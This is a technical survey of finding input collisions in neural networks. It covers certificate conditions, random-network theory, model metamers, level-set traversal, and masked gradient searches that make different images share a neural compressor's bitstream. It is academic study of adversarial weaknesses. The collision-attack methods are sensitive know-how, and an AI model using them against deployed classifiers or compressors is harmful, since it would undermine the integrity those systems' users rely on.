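In the tanh example, $f(u,v) = \tanh u + \tanh 2v$ and $x_0 = (0,0)$. The first minimum-norm step from $(1, 0.2)$ ended at $(0.846, -0.429)$, with a residual of size 0.0066. This point is 0.948 from $x_0$. The Jacobian there has length 1.16, and $L$ is about 3.08, so $L\rho/\sigma_x^2$ is about 0.015. An exact collision must therefore lie within 0.012 of this point.

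The damped search from $(3, 1.5)$ also ended with a small residual, about 0.008, but at the saturated point $(2.74, -3.54)$. The Jacobian there has length 0.017, and $L\rho/\sigma_x^2$ is about 90, so the test fails. The exact collisions in this example all lie on the line $u = -2v$, and the nearest one is 1.94 away despite the small residual.

In a real network, computing $\sigma_x$ is feasible because it only requires the eigenvalues of the $m$-by-$m$ matrix $JJ^\top$. Finding a valid $L$ is harder. Comparing Jacobians at sampled points near $x$ gives only a lower bound on $L$, but the certificate needs an upper bound. Without one, a small $L\rho/\sigma_x^2$ is good evidence of an exact collision but not a proof.

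### Where the assumptions fail

The guarantee at the start of a search is much harder to obtain than the certificate at the end. In the tanh example, the residual at $(1, 0.2)$ is 1.14 and the Jacobian has length 1.76. Since $\sigma$ can't be larger than 1.76, the ball in which the bounds must hold has a radius of at least 1.3. That ball contains $(1.9, 1.1)$, where the Jacobian has length 0.13, so $\sigma$ can be at most 0.13. This increases the radius to about 18, and the larger ball contains points where both tanh functions are nearly flat. No positive $\sigma$ satisfies the conditions, even though one step from this start reaches a point where the certificate works.

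Saturation causes this problem in any network with tanh units. At a pre-activation of 5, the slope of tanh is about 0.0002. If one of the chosen features comes from such a unit, its row of the Jacobian is tiny, and so is the smallest singular value. Dividing $\sigma$ by 10 multiplies the movement bound by 10 and the bound on the number of damped steps by roughly 100.

We can avoid saturation by choosing an activation function $\varphi$ whose slope never falls below some $c > 0$, such as a smoothed leaky ReLU. Polyak and Tremba study one layer of this kind, with $|\varphi''| \le M$. The general theorem applies in the whole input space if the weight matrix has rank $m$, but Polyak and Tremba get a better result by treating each unit separately. A damped step changes the pre-activation of unit $i$ by $-\eta r_i/\varphi'$, so the error in its feature is at most $\tfrac12 M\eta^2 r_i^2/c^2$. The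 guaranteed decrease per damped step is $c^2/(2M)$, however unequal the singular values of the weight matrix are.

In the test problem, the general theorem gave $\sigma^2/L = 0.0031$, while the unit-by-unit analysis gave 0.125 for the corresponding quantity, $c^2/M$. Using the larger value made the search much faster. The example mainly shows the value of knowing the network's structure, since we can solve a single layer like this directly by inverting $\varphi$ and solving a linear system.

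We can extend the guarantee to deep networks that use such an activation function, provided that its slope also has an upper bound, no layer is wider than the one before it, and every weight matrix has full row rank. If $s_k$ is the smallest singular value of the weight matrix in layer $k$, the Jacobian of a network with $K$ layers satisfies

$$\sigma \ge c^K s_1 s_2 \cdots s_K$$

at every input. $L$ is finite too, so the damped search converges from every start, although it may converge to $x_0$ if the start is too close. The bound can be very weak, however. With $c = 0.5$ and every $s_k = 1$, ten layers give $\sigma \ge 0.001$, and the limit on the number of steps contains a factor of $1/\sigma^2$, about a million. Many networks also widen at some point or use an activation function whose slope reaches zero, which breaks the argument.

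### Depth and ReLU

The Lipschitz constant can grow quickly with depth as well. Suppose that each of $K$ layers stretches distances by a factor of at most $a$, and that the layer's own Jacobian has Lipschitz constant $b$. An input change of length $h$ can grow to $a^{k-1}h$ before it enters layer $k$, where it changes the layer's Jacobian by up to $ba^{k-1}h$. The other layers can multiply that change by $a^{K-1}$. Adding the contributions of all layers gives

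$$L \le b\,a^{K-1}\,(1 + a + \cdots + a^{K-1}).$$

For $a = 1$, this is just $Kb$. For $a = 2$ and ten layers, it is about 524,000 times $b$.

This is an upper bound, but $L$ really can grow exponentially. For example, a network with one input that applies the function $2\tanh$ ten times has slope $2^{10} = 1024$ at zero. At a distance $t$ from zero, the slope is at least $1024 - Lt$, so at $t = 1024/L$ the output is at least $1024^2/(2L)$. The output never exceeds 2, so $L$ must be at least 262,144.

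Also, $\sigma$ is a minimum over the region and $L$ is a maximum, and the two may come from different points, so $\sigma^2/L$ can be much smaller than it would be at any single point on the search's route. Backtracking depends only on the curvature along that route, which is one reason a search can succeed even when the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

For ReLU networks, no finite $L$ holds everywhere. The slope of a ReLU jumps from 0 to 1 at zero, so two inputs on either side of the jump can have very different Jacobians however close they are. Between jumps the network is linear, so a full step is exact if it stays within the same piece. *A Newton-type Method for Non-smooth Under-determined Systems of Equations* (2025) adapts the method to functions with such kinks by replacing the Jacobian with a generalised derivative, which must still provide a suitable local linear approximation at the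 solutions.

### Random deep networks are nearly linear over short distances

In a wide ReLU network, the jumps in the gradient may be small enough to treat the network as nearly smooth. Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri prove this in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (2021) for networks with one output, a fixed number of layers and independent normal weights. With high probability, the gradient at an input of length $\sqrt n$ has a length of at least some constant that depends only on depth, and its change within a certain ball vanishes as the layers widen. Instead of a Lipschitz condition, they allow the gradient to change by a small amount even over tiny distances, and this amount shrinks as the width grows.

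They use this to prove that adversarial examples exist. The output of such a network is typically no larger than a constant, so a step along the gradient that is short compared with the input reverses the output's sign. This result is about sensitivity, and it falls short of a theorem about collisions in several ways.

With one output, the Jacobian's only singular value is the gradient's length, but a search that matches $m$ features needs a lower bound on the smallest of $m$ singular values. That value can be close to zero even if every row of the Jacobian is long, because the rows may be nearly parallel. The theorem also covers only a small ball, whose radius is the square root of the narrowest width divided by a high power of a logarithm. Two random inputs of length $\sqrt n$ are about $\sqrt{2n}$ apart, so a search that starts from an unrelated input has to leave the ball.

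The result also concerns a limit of very wide networks. For $\ell$ hidden layers, the proof assumes that the narrowest layer has at least about $(C\ell\log d_{\max})^{240\ell}$ units, where $d_{\max}$ is the largest width and $C$ is a constant. Even with $C = 1$, one hidden layer and a largest width of a million, this minimum has more than 270 digits. The proof doesn't aim for the smallest possible width, so real networks may well behave similarly, but the theorem doesn't establish that they do.

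Depth also has to stay fixed. Bartlett and colleagues prove that a random network can compute an almost constant function if its depth grows fast enough with the input dimension. All inputs then have nearly the same output. A pair with close outputs would be a poor near-collision because its outputs would be no closer than those of an ordinary pair.

In *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks*, Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir (2024) prove a related result for trained two-layer networks with one output and a smooth activation function whose slope stays above a positive bound. They assume that the training data lie in a low-dimensional linear subspace and that training changes only the first layer. They show that a step perpendicular to this subspace changes the perpendicular part of the gradient by only a small fraction if the step is short compared with the square root of the number of perpendicular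 dimensions.

The assumption about the data is important because gradient descent only adds multiples of the training inputs to the first-layer weights, so the parts of the weights perpendicular to those inputs keep their random initial values. The theorem therefore describes directions in which training hasn't changed the weights. In experiments, Melamed and colleagues also found that a linear approximation predicted trained models' outputs well after random or adversarial steps from a data point. They distinguish these intermediate distances from larger ones, over which networks are highly nonlinear. These findings are encouraging for a search that follows the level set in short steps, but less so for one that starts at another photograph.

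### Random equations with more unknowns than conditions

Stronger guarantees exist for random functions that aren't layered networks. Montanari and Subag (2023) study when an algorithm can solve $m$ random equations $F_i(x) = 0$ on the unit sphere in $n$ dimensions. The functions $F_i$ are independent, and the values of each $F_i$ at two points $x$ and $y$ are normally distributed with covariance $\xi(x \cdot y)$. For example, the functions can be polynomials with random normal coefficients. Both $m$ and $n$ grow while the ratio $m/n$ stays fixed.

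Their proof for gradient descent uses the same condition as our certificate, but at the start of the search. For infinitely short steps, the condition is $L\rho_0/\sigma_x^2 < 1/4$ at a random starting point, with derivatives taken along the sphere. At such a point, the residual is about $\sqrt m$ times a constant, the smallest singular value is a constant times $(\sqrt n - \sqrt m)$, and $L$ is at most a constant times $\sqrt n$. If $n$ is much larger than $m$, $L\rho_0/\sigma_x^2$ is then at most a constant times $\sqrt{m/n}$. Gradient descent therefore succeeds with high probability if $m/n$ is below a threshold that depends on $\xi$.

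Montanari and Subag also give an algorithm that finds near-solutions beyond this threshold. A near-solution is a point where the squared residual is at most $\varepsilon m$, for any fixed $\varepsilon > 0$. The algorithm first uses gradients to find a point where the squared residual is nearly stationary on a smaller sphere, then uses second derivatives to reduce the residual further in perpendicular directions.

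How much this improves on gradient descent depends on the equations. Suppose each is a random polynomial of high degree $p$ plus a random constant with variance $\gamma \log p$, where $\gamma > 1$. Solutions exist for $m/n$ up to about $1/\gamma$. The new algorithm finds near-solutions up to about $4/(\gamma \log p)$, while gradient descent is only proven to find them up to a constant divided by $\gamma(\log p)^2$. Montanari and Subag prove in *Tight Lipschitz Hardness for Solving Random Polynomial Equations* (2026) that the new algorithm's threshold is the best possible for algorithms whose output is suitably Lipschitz continuous in the coefficients.

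The collision equations $f(x) = f(x_0)$ differ from these because $x_0$ always solves them. For random functions of this type, however, we can exclude it by considering only unit vectors $x$ perpendicular to a fixed unit vector $x_0$. For these inputs, the covariance of $f_i(x) - f_i(x_0)$ and $f_i(y) - f_i(x_0)$ is

$$\xi(x\cdot y) + \xi(1) - 2\xi(0).$$

This again depends only on $x \cdot y$, so the theorems apply to the differences. Any near-solution they provide is a near-collision at distance $\sqrt 2$ from $x_0$.

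For example, let $f_i(x) = 2g_i \cdot x + x^\top G_i x$, where the vectors $g_i$ and matrices $G_i$ have independent standard normal entries. Then $\xi(t) = 4t + t^2$, and the covariance function of the differences is $5 + 4t + t^2$. In cases like this, Montanari and Subag's threshold for $m/n$ is the derivative of the covariance function at 1 divided by its value there, which is $6/10$ here. If $m < 0.6n$, their algorithm finds near-collisions perpendicular to $x_0$ with high probability. If $m > 0.6n$, there are none on that part of the sphere once the tolerance is small enough.

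This result holds with far less compression than the condition $n > 9m$ requires, but only for random quadratic functions. Montanari and Subag also simulated equations that are closer to neural networks. Each was an average of nonlinear functions of random projections, like a two-layer network in which every feature has its own hidden units. The results agreed well with the theory, and stochastic gradient descent did almost as well as the optimal algorithm. But the weights were still random, and the simulations looked for solutions of $F(x) = 0$ rather than for a second input with the same features as a given one.

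### A collision theorem for flat activation functions

*Collision Resistance of Single-Layer Neural Nets*, by Benedetti and colleagues, proves a theorem about finding collisions in a network with one layer of random weights. The input entries are $+1$ or $-1$, and the activation function outputs $+1$ or $-1$ and is constant above some threshold $\kappa$. If $m/n$ is small enough and $\kappa$ is at most a constant times $\sqrt{n/m}$, an efficient algorithm finds, with at least a constant probability, two colliding inputs that differ in a fixed fraction of their entries.

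The algorithm gives the two inputs opposite signs in an initial block of entries. It then chooses the remaining signs one at a time, using the same sign in both inputs, to raise the pre-activations. For each unit, it tracks the smaller of the two pre-activations. Once all these minimums exceed $\kappa$, every unit is on the flat part of the activation function and both inputs give the same output.

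So this algorithm depends on the kind of flatness that ruins the bound on $\sigma$ in a gradient search. Benedetti and colleagues restrict the inputs to $+1$ and $-1$ because, with real inputs, the null space of the weight matrix gives collisions immediately. Their theorem doesn't cover networks with several smooth layers and real inputs.

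## What have searches through deep trained networks found?

The guarantees above cover single layers, random weights or networks of a restricted shape. For ordinary trained networks, we have to run a search, then measure how far apart the inputs end up and how closely their features match.

### Do residual networks preserve distances?

Smith and colleagues searched for collisions to test a common argument about uncertainty estimation. Detectors that use features to measure familiarity fail if an unfamiliar input collides with a familiar one. A bi-Lipschitz feature map would rule this out, because it changes every distance by a factor between two fixed positive bounds. Earlier work had used this argument to justify a way of training residual networks, or ResNets.

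A ResNet is largely a chain of blocks that compute $x + g(x)$, where $g$ consists of a few ordinary layers. If $g$ stretches distances by a factor of at most $a < 1$, then

$$\|(x+g(x)) - (y+g(y))\| \ge (1-a)\|x-y\|,$$

so the block can't merge two inputs. But practical ResNets also shrink the image on its way through the network, and Smith and colleagues prove that a map from $n$ inputs to $m < n$ features is never bi-Lipschitz. The proof uses invariance of domain, the same theorem that guarantees collisions.

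They then asked which differences the shrinking removes. A typical shrinking layer computes an ordinary convolution and keeps every second pixel in each direction. A row of values 1, 0, 1, 0 then gives the same result as a row of 1s. This step generally preserves patterns that vary slowly across the image (low spatial frequencies) but makes rapidly varying patterns look like slower ones. After two such layers, only the lowest quarter of the frequency range survives intact. Blurring the image before dropping pixels prevents this mix-up but loses just as many dimensions.

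This suggests that two images should keep different features if they differ mainly in their low frequencies. Smith and colleagues state a theorem to this effect for blocks with $a < 1$. The theorem requires low frequencies to dominate the difference between the two inputs to each ReLU, meaning that no other frequency band of the same width contains more of that difference.

However, the theorem is false as stated, because a ReLU can turn high-frequency differences into low-frequency ones. One counterexample uses rows of three pixels, with the average as the low-frequency part. The rows $(1, 1, -5)$ and $(2.9, 2.9, -5.8)$ have averages of $-1$ and 0. Their difference has an average of 1 and two other frequency components of size 0.9, so the low frequency dominates. If $g(x) = -\tfrac{15}{19}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, then $a < 1$, but both outputs have an average of $-\tfrac{29}{19}$, so the block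 has removed the low-frequency difference.

The theorem's conclusion may still hold for most natural images. Smith and colleagues trained ResNets on three image collections and compared pairs of ordinary images. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, $g$ shrank the low-frequency difference in every pair they tested, even in networks trained without a limit on $a$. On MNIST, the share of pairs whose difference shrank fell to 55% in the first block of one group of networks.

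### What the distance-preservation search found

The search found exceptions that ordinary images hadn't revealed. It used the uncorrected walk described earlier, which starts near $x_0$ and takes random steps perpendicular to the gradient of the feature distance. Smith and colleagues ran it with steps of any frequency, then with only high or only low frequencies. The table gives the feature distances on CIFAR-10 after the input had moved about 4.47 in each case.

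| Limit on $a$ in training | Any frequency | High | Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.55 |
| None | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.48 |

Low-frequency changes affected the features less than high-frequency changes did, which is the opposite of what the theory predicts. Smith and colleagues say this is because the theorem's condition doesn't hold inside the network. When they added a filter after every block to remove high frequencies, the search no longer found low-frequency changes that left the features nearly the same. This supports their explanation, but the filters also made the classifier much less accurate.

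It's harder to say whether these pairs are near-collisions. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, so a distance of 4.47 means each number typically changes by only 0.08. Smith and colleagues report no feature distance for ordinary pairs of images, so we can't tell whether 0.67 is small. They also don't compare the search with a random walk that skips the projection.

That comparison would be useful because the projection removes only one direction. The gradient of the feature distance is $J^\top r/\|r\|$. If a step $t$ is perpendicular to it, then $r \cdot Jt = 0$, and the linear approximation predicts a new squared residual of

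$$\|r + Jt\|^2 = \|r\|^2 + \|Jt\|^2.$$

The residual therefore grows unless $t$ also lies in the null space of $J$.

The version that uses the null space appears only in the paper's appendix, without results, because Smith and colleagues thought $J$ and its singular value decomposition took too much computation. A standard ResNet of the type they used for CIFAR-10 ends in 640 features, so each step takes 640 reverse-mode products to compute $J$, plus the decomposition, compared with one product for the gradient. But the conjugate gradient method can compute a null-space projection from products with $J$ and $J^\top$, without the decomposition, so the objection applies more to this algorithm than to null-space search in general.

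### From one photograph to another

The level-set traversal of Balasubramanian and colleagues covers a much larger distance but preserves only the network's confidence in the starting photograph's class. For example, it moves from a photograph of a goose towards one of a terrier while keeping the confidence in "goose" high. They ran it from about 1,000 ImageNet photographs to five targets each, with 400 steps per pair. They tested two networks, a ResNet-50 and the vision transformer DeiT-S, each in an ordinary version and a version trained to resist adversarial examples.

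| Network | Confidence at the start | Average confidence on the straight path | Typical pixel difference from the target | LPIPS distance from the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.008 | 0.002 |
| ResNet-50, robust | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.029 | 0.057 |
| DeiT-S | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.011 | 0.024 |
| DeiT-S, robust | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.046 | 0.219 |

For the ordinary ResNet-50, the final image differs from the terrier photograph by about 2 levels on the usual 0 to 255 scale. People see a terrier, but the network labels it a goose with high confidence. The image is an ordinary adversarial example relative to the terrier photograph, but it also shows that a large change to the goose photograph can leave the network's label unchanged.

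The walk also goes almost straight to the target. Each step covers 1% of the remaining difference, so 400 steps in a straight line would leave 1.8%, and the actual remainder was only slightly larger. The study adds to earlier work on adversarial examples by showing that the network's confidence in "goose" stays high along the whole straight line from the goose photograph to the final image. As a control, Balasubramanian and colleagues made 1,000 images with a standard attack and drew a line from each to a real photograph of the class the attack imitates. Confidence in that class was high at both ends but fell almost to zero in between.

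The robust networks provide better evidence of excessive invariance. Their training protected them against changes of up to 4 levels per pixel value. The final images for the robust ResNet-50 look like their targets but differ from them by far more than that in some pixels, so the differences aren't the small adversarial changes that the training was meant to prevent. Balasubramanian and colleagues also measured the network's confidence across triangles between a starting photograph and two final images. It averaged 0.83 for the robust ResNet-50 and 0.56 for the ordinary one, although the robust network was less confident on the starting photographs. This agrees with Tramèr and colleagues' finding that robust training can make a network overly invariant.

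The study also shows why a walk needs correction. Without the small push that raises the confidence after each step, the typical difference from the target was 0.093, about a quarter of the distance between the two original photographs. With the push, which changed each pixel value by at most 0.0002, the typical difference was 0.008.

DeiT-S is a transformer with a smooth activation function (GELU) and continuous inputs. Its first layer turns each patch of 768 numbers into 384, so at least half of the input dimensions have no effect on the output, and the walk can change them freely. Changes to the remaining dimensions must still keep the confidence high. The results for the ordinary DeiT-S are close to those for the ordinary ResNet-50.

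None of this establishes a feature collision, though, because two images with the same confidence can have very different features in every earlier layer.

### Images that match a whole layer

In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (2023), Feather, Leclerc and colleagues matched all the activations at a chosen layer to those of a natural image or sound. In perception research, metamers are physically different stimuli that an observer can't tell apart. A model metamer is the equivalent for a network and, in this report's terms, a near-collision with the natural image or sound.

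Their search starts from noise and uses gradient descent to minimise the relative feature distance

$$\frac{\|f(x) - f(x_0)\|}{\|f(x_0)\|}.$$

The search by Feather and colleagues ran for 24,000 steps, with a maximum step length that started at 1 and halved every 3,000 steps. ReLU layers were difficult to match because many units started at zero, where they have no gradient. They therefore set the derivative of the ReLU at the matched layer to 1 everywhere. This no longer gives the true gradient of the loss, but it lets the search reactivate those units.

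Feather and colleagues kept a metamer only if its features matched the original's better than chance on three measures and the network gave both inputs the same label. They judged chance from a million random pairs of training examples, which is a useful control but a looser standard than a small fixed tolerance $\delta$. They report that the matches were generally good, with correlations close to 1.

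People then tried to sort the images into 16 categories. They recognised most metamers from the early layers of ten vision networks, but their accuracy fell almost to chance for metamers from the last layers. The networks still classified these images as accurately as the originals. Two speech networks gave similar results when people had to identify a word from 793 options. Metamers from networks trained without labels were no easier for people to recognise, so the mismatch doesn't come from training on human categories.

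These results are stronger evidence of collisions than matching a single confidence value, because the two inputs agree across a whole layer and people can't recognise one of them. They are weaker evidence of what most colliding images look like. A gradient step has no component in the null space of $J$, so if $f$ were linear, the search would leave any noise there unchanged. In a deep network the null space changes from point to point, but a search that starts from noise can still keep much of that noise. Feather and colleagues acknowledge that their method may not sample a network's metamers evenly.

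A penalty on abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels made the metamers somewhat easier to recognise. Adversarial training helped more, while training with random perturbations of the same size didn't have this effect. But metamers from late layers remained harder to recognise than natural images in every network. Among adversarially trained networks, the more robust ones didn't reliably have more recognisable metamers.

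Other networks tended to fail to recognise the same metamers that people did. Feather and colleagues conclude that many of the invariances are specific to one network and not required by the recognition task. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) supports this conclusion. It confirms that late-layer metamers of single networks are unrecognisable, then generates metamers for several networks at once by switching between the networks every few optimisation steps. With a suitable optimisation method, these images can look natural. This makes sense geometrically because each additional network adds equations that the image must satisfy, which leaves fewer directions in which noise can persist.

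Metamer searches also have no term that rewards distance from the original. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) compares metamers with images from SnS, a search that doesn't use gradients. At every depth, the metamers were much closer to the original image than the SnS images, which were even further away than ordinary natural images. This shows that a network's invariances can extend much further from an image than its metamers do. It doesn't show that gradients are the cause, because the two methods also have different objectives. The same study includes vision transformers, and *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) applies metamers to networks that process graphs.

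### Different images with the same compressed file

Metamers match only approximately, but rounding can make an approximate match exact. A neural image compressor uses an encoder network $f$ to turn an image into a list of real numbers, rounds them to whole numbers, and losslessly packs these into a string of bits called the bitstream. If two images give the same whole numbers, their compressed files are identical, and so are the images that the decoder reconstructs.

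Rounding makes the search in the circle example easier. If we round the feature, every input with a value between 24.5 and 25.5 gives 25, so the circle of radius 5 becomes a ring between radii of about 4.95 and 5.05. The ring is two-dimensional, like the input space, and a search only has to reach some point inside it. In a compressor, every encoder output has to fall in the right interval at once. A small overall residual may not be enough, because 2.499 rounds to 2 and 2.501 rounds to 3.

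Madden, Dorje and Li (2025), in *Bitstream Collisions in Neural Image Compression via Adversarial Perturbations*, searched for such collisions. Rounding has a derivative of zero almost everywhere, so gradient descent can't work on the bitstream directly. They left the rounding out of the loss and, starting from an unrelated source image, minimised $\|f(x) - f(x_0)\|$, where $x_0$ is the target image. After each step, they compressed the current image and stopped if its bitstream matched the target's.

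Plain gradient descent usually failed. Either the residual stayed too large or the source image turned into a copy of the target, which is the fall back to $x_0$ described earlier. The encoder largely preserves the layout of the image, so matching its outputs tends to reproduce the target patch by patch. Madden and colleagues prevented this copying with a mask that sets most of the gradient to zero. The most effective mask let the search change only one row of pixels in three. The other rows kept their source values, which guarantees that the result differs from the target.

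The experiments used three compressors and 256 by 256 pixel images from three collections. Two of the compressors were versions of Factorized Prior. The third, Scale Hyperprior, also encodes information about how widely the encoder's outputs vary. The table shows how often the search produced an exact collision, with ranges across the collections.

| Quality setting | Factorized Prior (both versions) | Scale Hyperprior |
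|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 5–33% |
| 2 | 100% | 4–17% |
| 3 | 100% | 0% |
| 4 | 32–94% | 0% |
| 5 and above | 0% | 0% |

Higher quality settings give longer bitstreams, so more information has to match. Scale Hyperprior was harder to attack than the other models, even with 20,000 steps instead of 5,000.

The colliding images are clearly different from their targets, but they are visibly altered versions of their sources. For Factorized Prior at the three lowest settings, their average distance per pixel was 0.71 to 0.93 from the target and 0.53 to 0.72 from the source. On a structural similarity measure that gives identical images a score of 1, all the images produced for these models, including failures, averaged about 0.74 with the source and 0.13 with the target. Madden and colleagues did not limit the distortion. The search also treats pixels as real numbers, so saving a result as an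 ordinary image file could break the collision.

Two standard attacks found no collisions, but one of them, projected gradient descent, could change each pixel value by at most 0.1. With a larger limit, it succeeded in 5% of cases, though the images then had almost no similarity to their sources. The mask is therefore an improvement, although a smaller one than the success rates alone suggest.

The high transfer rate between two versions of Factorized Prior also needs independent confirmation. Between 90% and 97% of collisions found for one version worked on the other, while none transferred to or from Scale Hyperprior. An exact match normally depends on the network's weights, so this rate is surprising if the two versions were trained separately. The two versions also had identical success rates in every test.

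### Why precision and distance matter

Madden and colleagues found no collisions until they turned off a graphics-card feature that speeds up calculations by reducing their precision. With the feature on, the loss could get just as small, but the bitstreams almost never matched. A compressor may have thousands of encoder outputs, and some are likely to lie so close to a rounding boundary that a tiny error can change the bitstream. If 10,000 outputs were spread evenly between the boundaries, the closest would typically be only about 0.00005 away.

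They propose lower numerical precision as a defence. When they converted parts of the compressors to half precision, the search's success rate at the lowest quality setting fell to zero on both collections they tested. This stops their search, but it doesn't remove the collisions. An image of this size takes about 1.57 million bits to store uncompressed, so a bitstream of 10,000 bits must represent an enormous number of images. A search adapted to low precision might still find different-looking images that share a bitstream.

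JPEG has collisions for the same reason, but Madden and colleagues found none between images that looked different. They attribute this to JPEG's transform, which is orthogonal and so preserves distances. Two images with the same rounded coefficients can therefore differ only by what the rounding removed. A neural encoder can shrink some distances greatly, so very different images may have nearly the same outputs.

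To put a limit on this, they bound the distance between colliding images by a multiple of

$$C = \max_{x,y} \frac{\|x-y\|}{\|f(x)-f(y)\|}.$$

If the encoder has fewer outputs than inputs, however, some pairs collide even before rounding, so $C$ is infinite and the bound does not limit how different the images can be. A useful version would have to cover only natural images or some other restricted set.

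### Gradients or the full linearised step?

The four main searches differ in what they hold fixed and how they keep the two inputs apart.

| Search | Quantity it controls | What keeps the inputs apart | Derivatives in the experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smith and colleagues | Length of the residual | Random steps away from $x_0$ | One gradient |
| Balasubramanian and colleagues | Confidence in one class | Steps towards another photograph | One gradient |
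| Feather and colleagues | All activations at one layer | A start from noise | One gradient |
| Madden and colleagues | All encoder outputs before rounding | Pixels that can't change | One gradient, with a mask |

None of these experiments used the minimum-norm step for a full feature vector. Level-set traversal comes closest. It works with a single output, whose Jacobian is its gradient, so its projection gives a true null-space step. However, it corrects with a small, bounded step instead of the exact step back to the level set.

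The difference could be considerable for metamers and bitstreams, because gradient descent is slow to remove the residual in weak directions. By the earlier estimate, one linearised step with 50 conjugate gradient iterations requires about as much computation as 50 gradient steps. The 24,000 gradient steps for one metamer therefore require about as much computation as 480 linearised steps. Whether those linearised steps would give a closer match depends on how quickly the Jacobian changes and on the size of its smallest singular values.

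The minimum-norm formula also works with a mask. If $J_S$ contains only the columns of $J$ for the pixels that may change, their shortest step is

$$d_S = -J_S^\top (J_S J_S^\top)^{-1} r.$$

This requires $J_S$ to have rank $m$, so at least $m$ pixel values must stay free. Fixing two-thirds of the pixels keeps the images different, but it reduces the number of free inputs per feature to a third of its original value. If a mask fixes too many pixels, there may be no collision to find.

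## Why does the search fail when inputs must be whole numbers?

An ordinary image file stores pixel values as whole numbers from 0 to 255, while the searches described so far treat them as real numbers. If a search finds an exact collision and we round every pixel value to the nearest whole number, the features no longer match exactly.

Rounding changes each input by some $e_i$ between $-\tfrac12$ and $\tfrac12$. For a linear layer $f(x) = Wx$, it changes the features by $We$. Suppose that the entries of $W$ are independent standard normal numbers. If $e$ doesn't depend on $W$, each feature changes by a normally distributed amount with variance $\|e\|^2$. A number spread evenly between $-\tfrac12$ and $\tfrac12$ has a mean square of $\tfrac1{12}$, so $\|e\|^2 \approx n/12$. Adding up the squared changes of all $m$ features gives

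$$\|We\| \approx \sqrt{\frac{mn}{12}}.$$

With 784 inputs and 256 units, the rounded pair's features are about 129 apart. If we choose two inputs 2,000 apart without looking at $W$, so that a typical pixel differs by about 71, their features are about $2{,}000 \times \sqrt{256} = 32{,}000$ apart. The rounded pair's features are therefore about 250 times closer than usual, and the chance that a random pair of inputs 2,000 apart would have features this close is less than 1 in $10^{550}$. The rounded pair is still a near-collision if the tolerance is 200, but the search has failed if the tolerance is 1.

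The estimate is slightly idealised because the rounding error $e$ depends on $W$ through the real-valued solution. But the largest singular value of $W$ is about $28 + 16 = 44$ and $\|e\|$ is at most 14, so the residual can't be much larger than 616. For a smooth deep network, we can replace $W$ with the Jacobian $J$ at the solution. The typical residual is then the square root of the sum of the squared entries of $J$, divided by $\sqrt{12}$, as long as the linear approximation holds over the rounding distance.

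### Why another step doesn't help

With real inputs, one more minimum-norm step would remove the residual of a linear layer. After rounding, that step only undoes the part of $e$ that affects the features. In our example, the step's entries are typically about 0.16 in size, so nearly all of them round to zero and the search stalls. Damping makes this worse because it shortens the step. The smallest possible move changes one input by 1, which changes the features by about $\sqrt{256} = 16$.

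We can instead try changing one input at a time. Changing input $j$ by 1 in the better direction changes the squared residual by about $256 - 2|r \cdot w_j|$, where $w_j$ is column $j$ of $W$, so the residual shrinks only if $|r \cdot w_j| > 128$. Many columns meet this condition when the residual is 129, but when it is 40, the largest of the 784 values of $|r \cdot w_j|$ is typically only about 130, so this search usually stalls before the residual falls much below 40.

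Far better pairs exist. There are $256^{784}$ possible images, and about half of them have features within a ball of radius 33,000. If the features of every two of these images were more than $\delta$ apart, we could draw a ball of radius $\delta/2$ around each of them without any overlap. Comparing volumes shows that this is impossible once $\delta$ is larger than about

$$\frac{2 \times 33{,}000}{256^{784/256}} \approx 0.003.$$

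So some pair of images has features within about 0.003 of each other, but the counting argument doesn't identify the pair.

### Short integer combinations

The difference $d$ between two inputs is a list of whole numbers, and $Wd$ is the sum of the columns of $W$, each multiplied by the corresponding number in $d$. Finding a collision in a linear layer therefore means finding whole numbers, not all zero and not too large, that make this sum close to zero.

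In a layer with two real inputs and one feature, $f(u,v) = u + \sqrt2\,v$, adding any nonzero multiple of $(\sqrt2, -1)$ to the input leaves the feature unchanged, which is an exact collision. Ten times this vector is about $(14.14, -10)$, which rounds to $(14,-10)$ and changes the feature by 0.142. But $(17,-12)$ changes it by only 0.029, the smallest change possible for a nonzero whole-number vector with entries up to 20. No nonzero whole-number vector gives exactly zero, because $\sqrt2$ is irrational. Continued fractions give the good solutions for two inputs, but no efficient method is known for finding the best combination of hundreds of columns.

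This is a lattice problem. A lattice is the set of all whole-number combinations of some fixed vectors. We can turn each column $w_j$ into a longer vector by appending a list of $n$ numbers that has a 1 in position $j$ and zeros elsewhere. If we also multiply the original part by a large number $M$, the combinations have the form

$$(M\,Wd,\; d).$$

A good near-collision is a short vector in this lattice, because a short vector has both a small $Wd$ and a small $d$. The LLL algorithm is the standard efficient method for finding short lattice vectors, but it only guarantees a length within some factor of the shortest, and that factor grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. LLL works well for small problems, but its guarantee is of little use for hundreds of inputs.

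Cryptographers have long used the difficulty of searching over whole numbers. *Are Neural Networks Collision Resistant?*, by Benedetti and colleagues, describes Ajtai's hash function, which maps a list $x$ of zeros and ones to $Ax$ modulo $q$, where $A$ is a random matrix of whole numbers. Two colliding inputs differ by a nonzero vector $d$ with entries $-1$, 0 and 1 for which $Ad$ is zero modulo $q$. For suitable sizes of $A$ and $q$, an efficient way to find such vectors would also solve lattice problems that researchers believe are hard even for quantum computers.

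This result doesn't apply directly to a neural network layer, because a layer has no modulus and we want $Wd$ to be small rather than exactly zero. Trained weights can also make the problem much easier than random ones. For example, if a layer's weights for a corner pixel are all zero, changing that pixel by a whole number gives an exact collision.

### Cool and KernelRound

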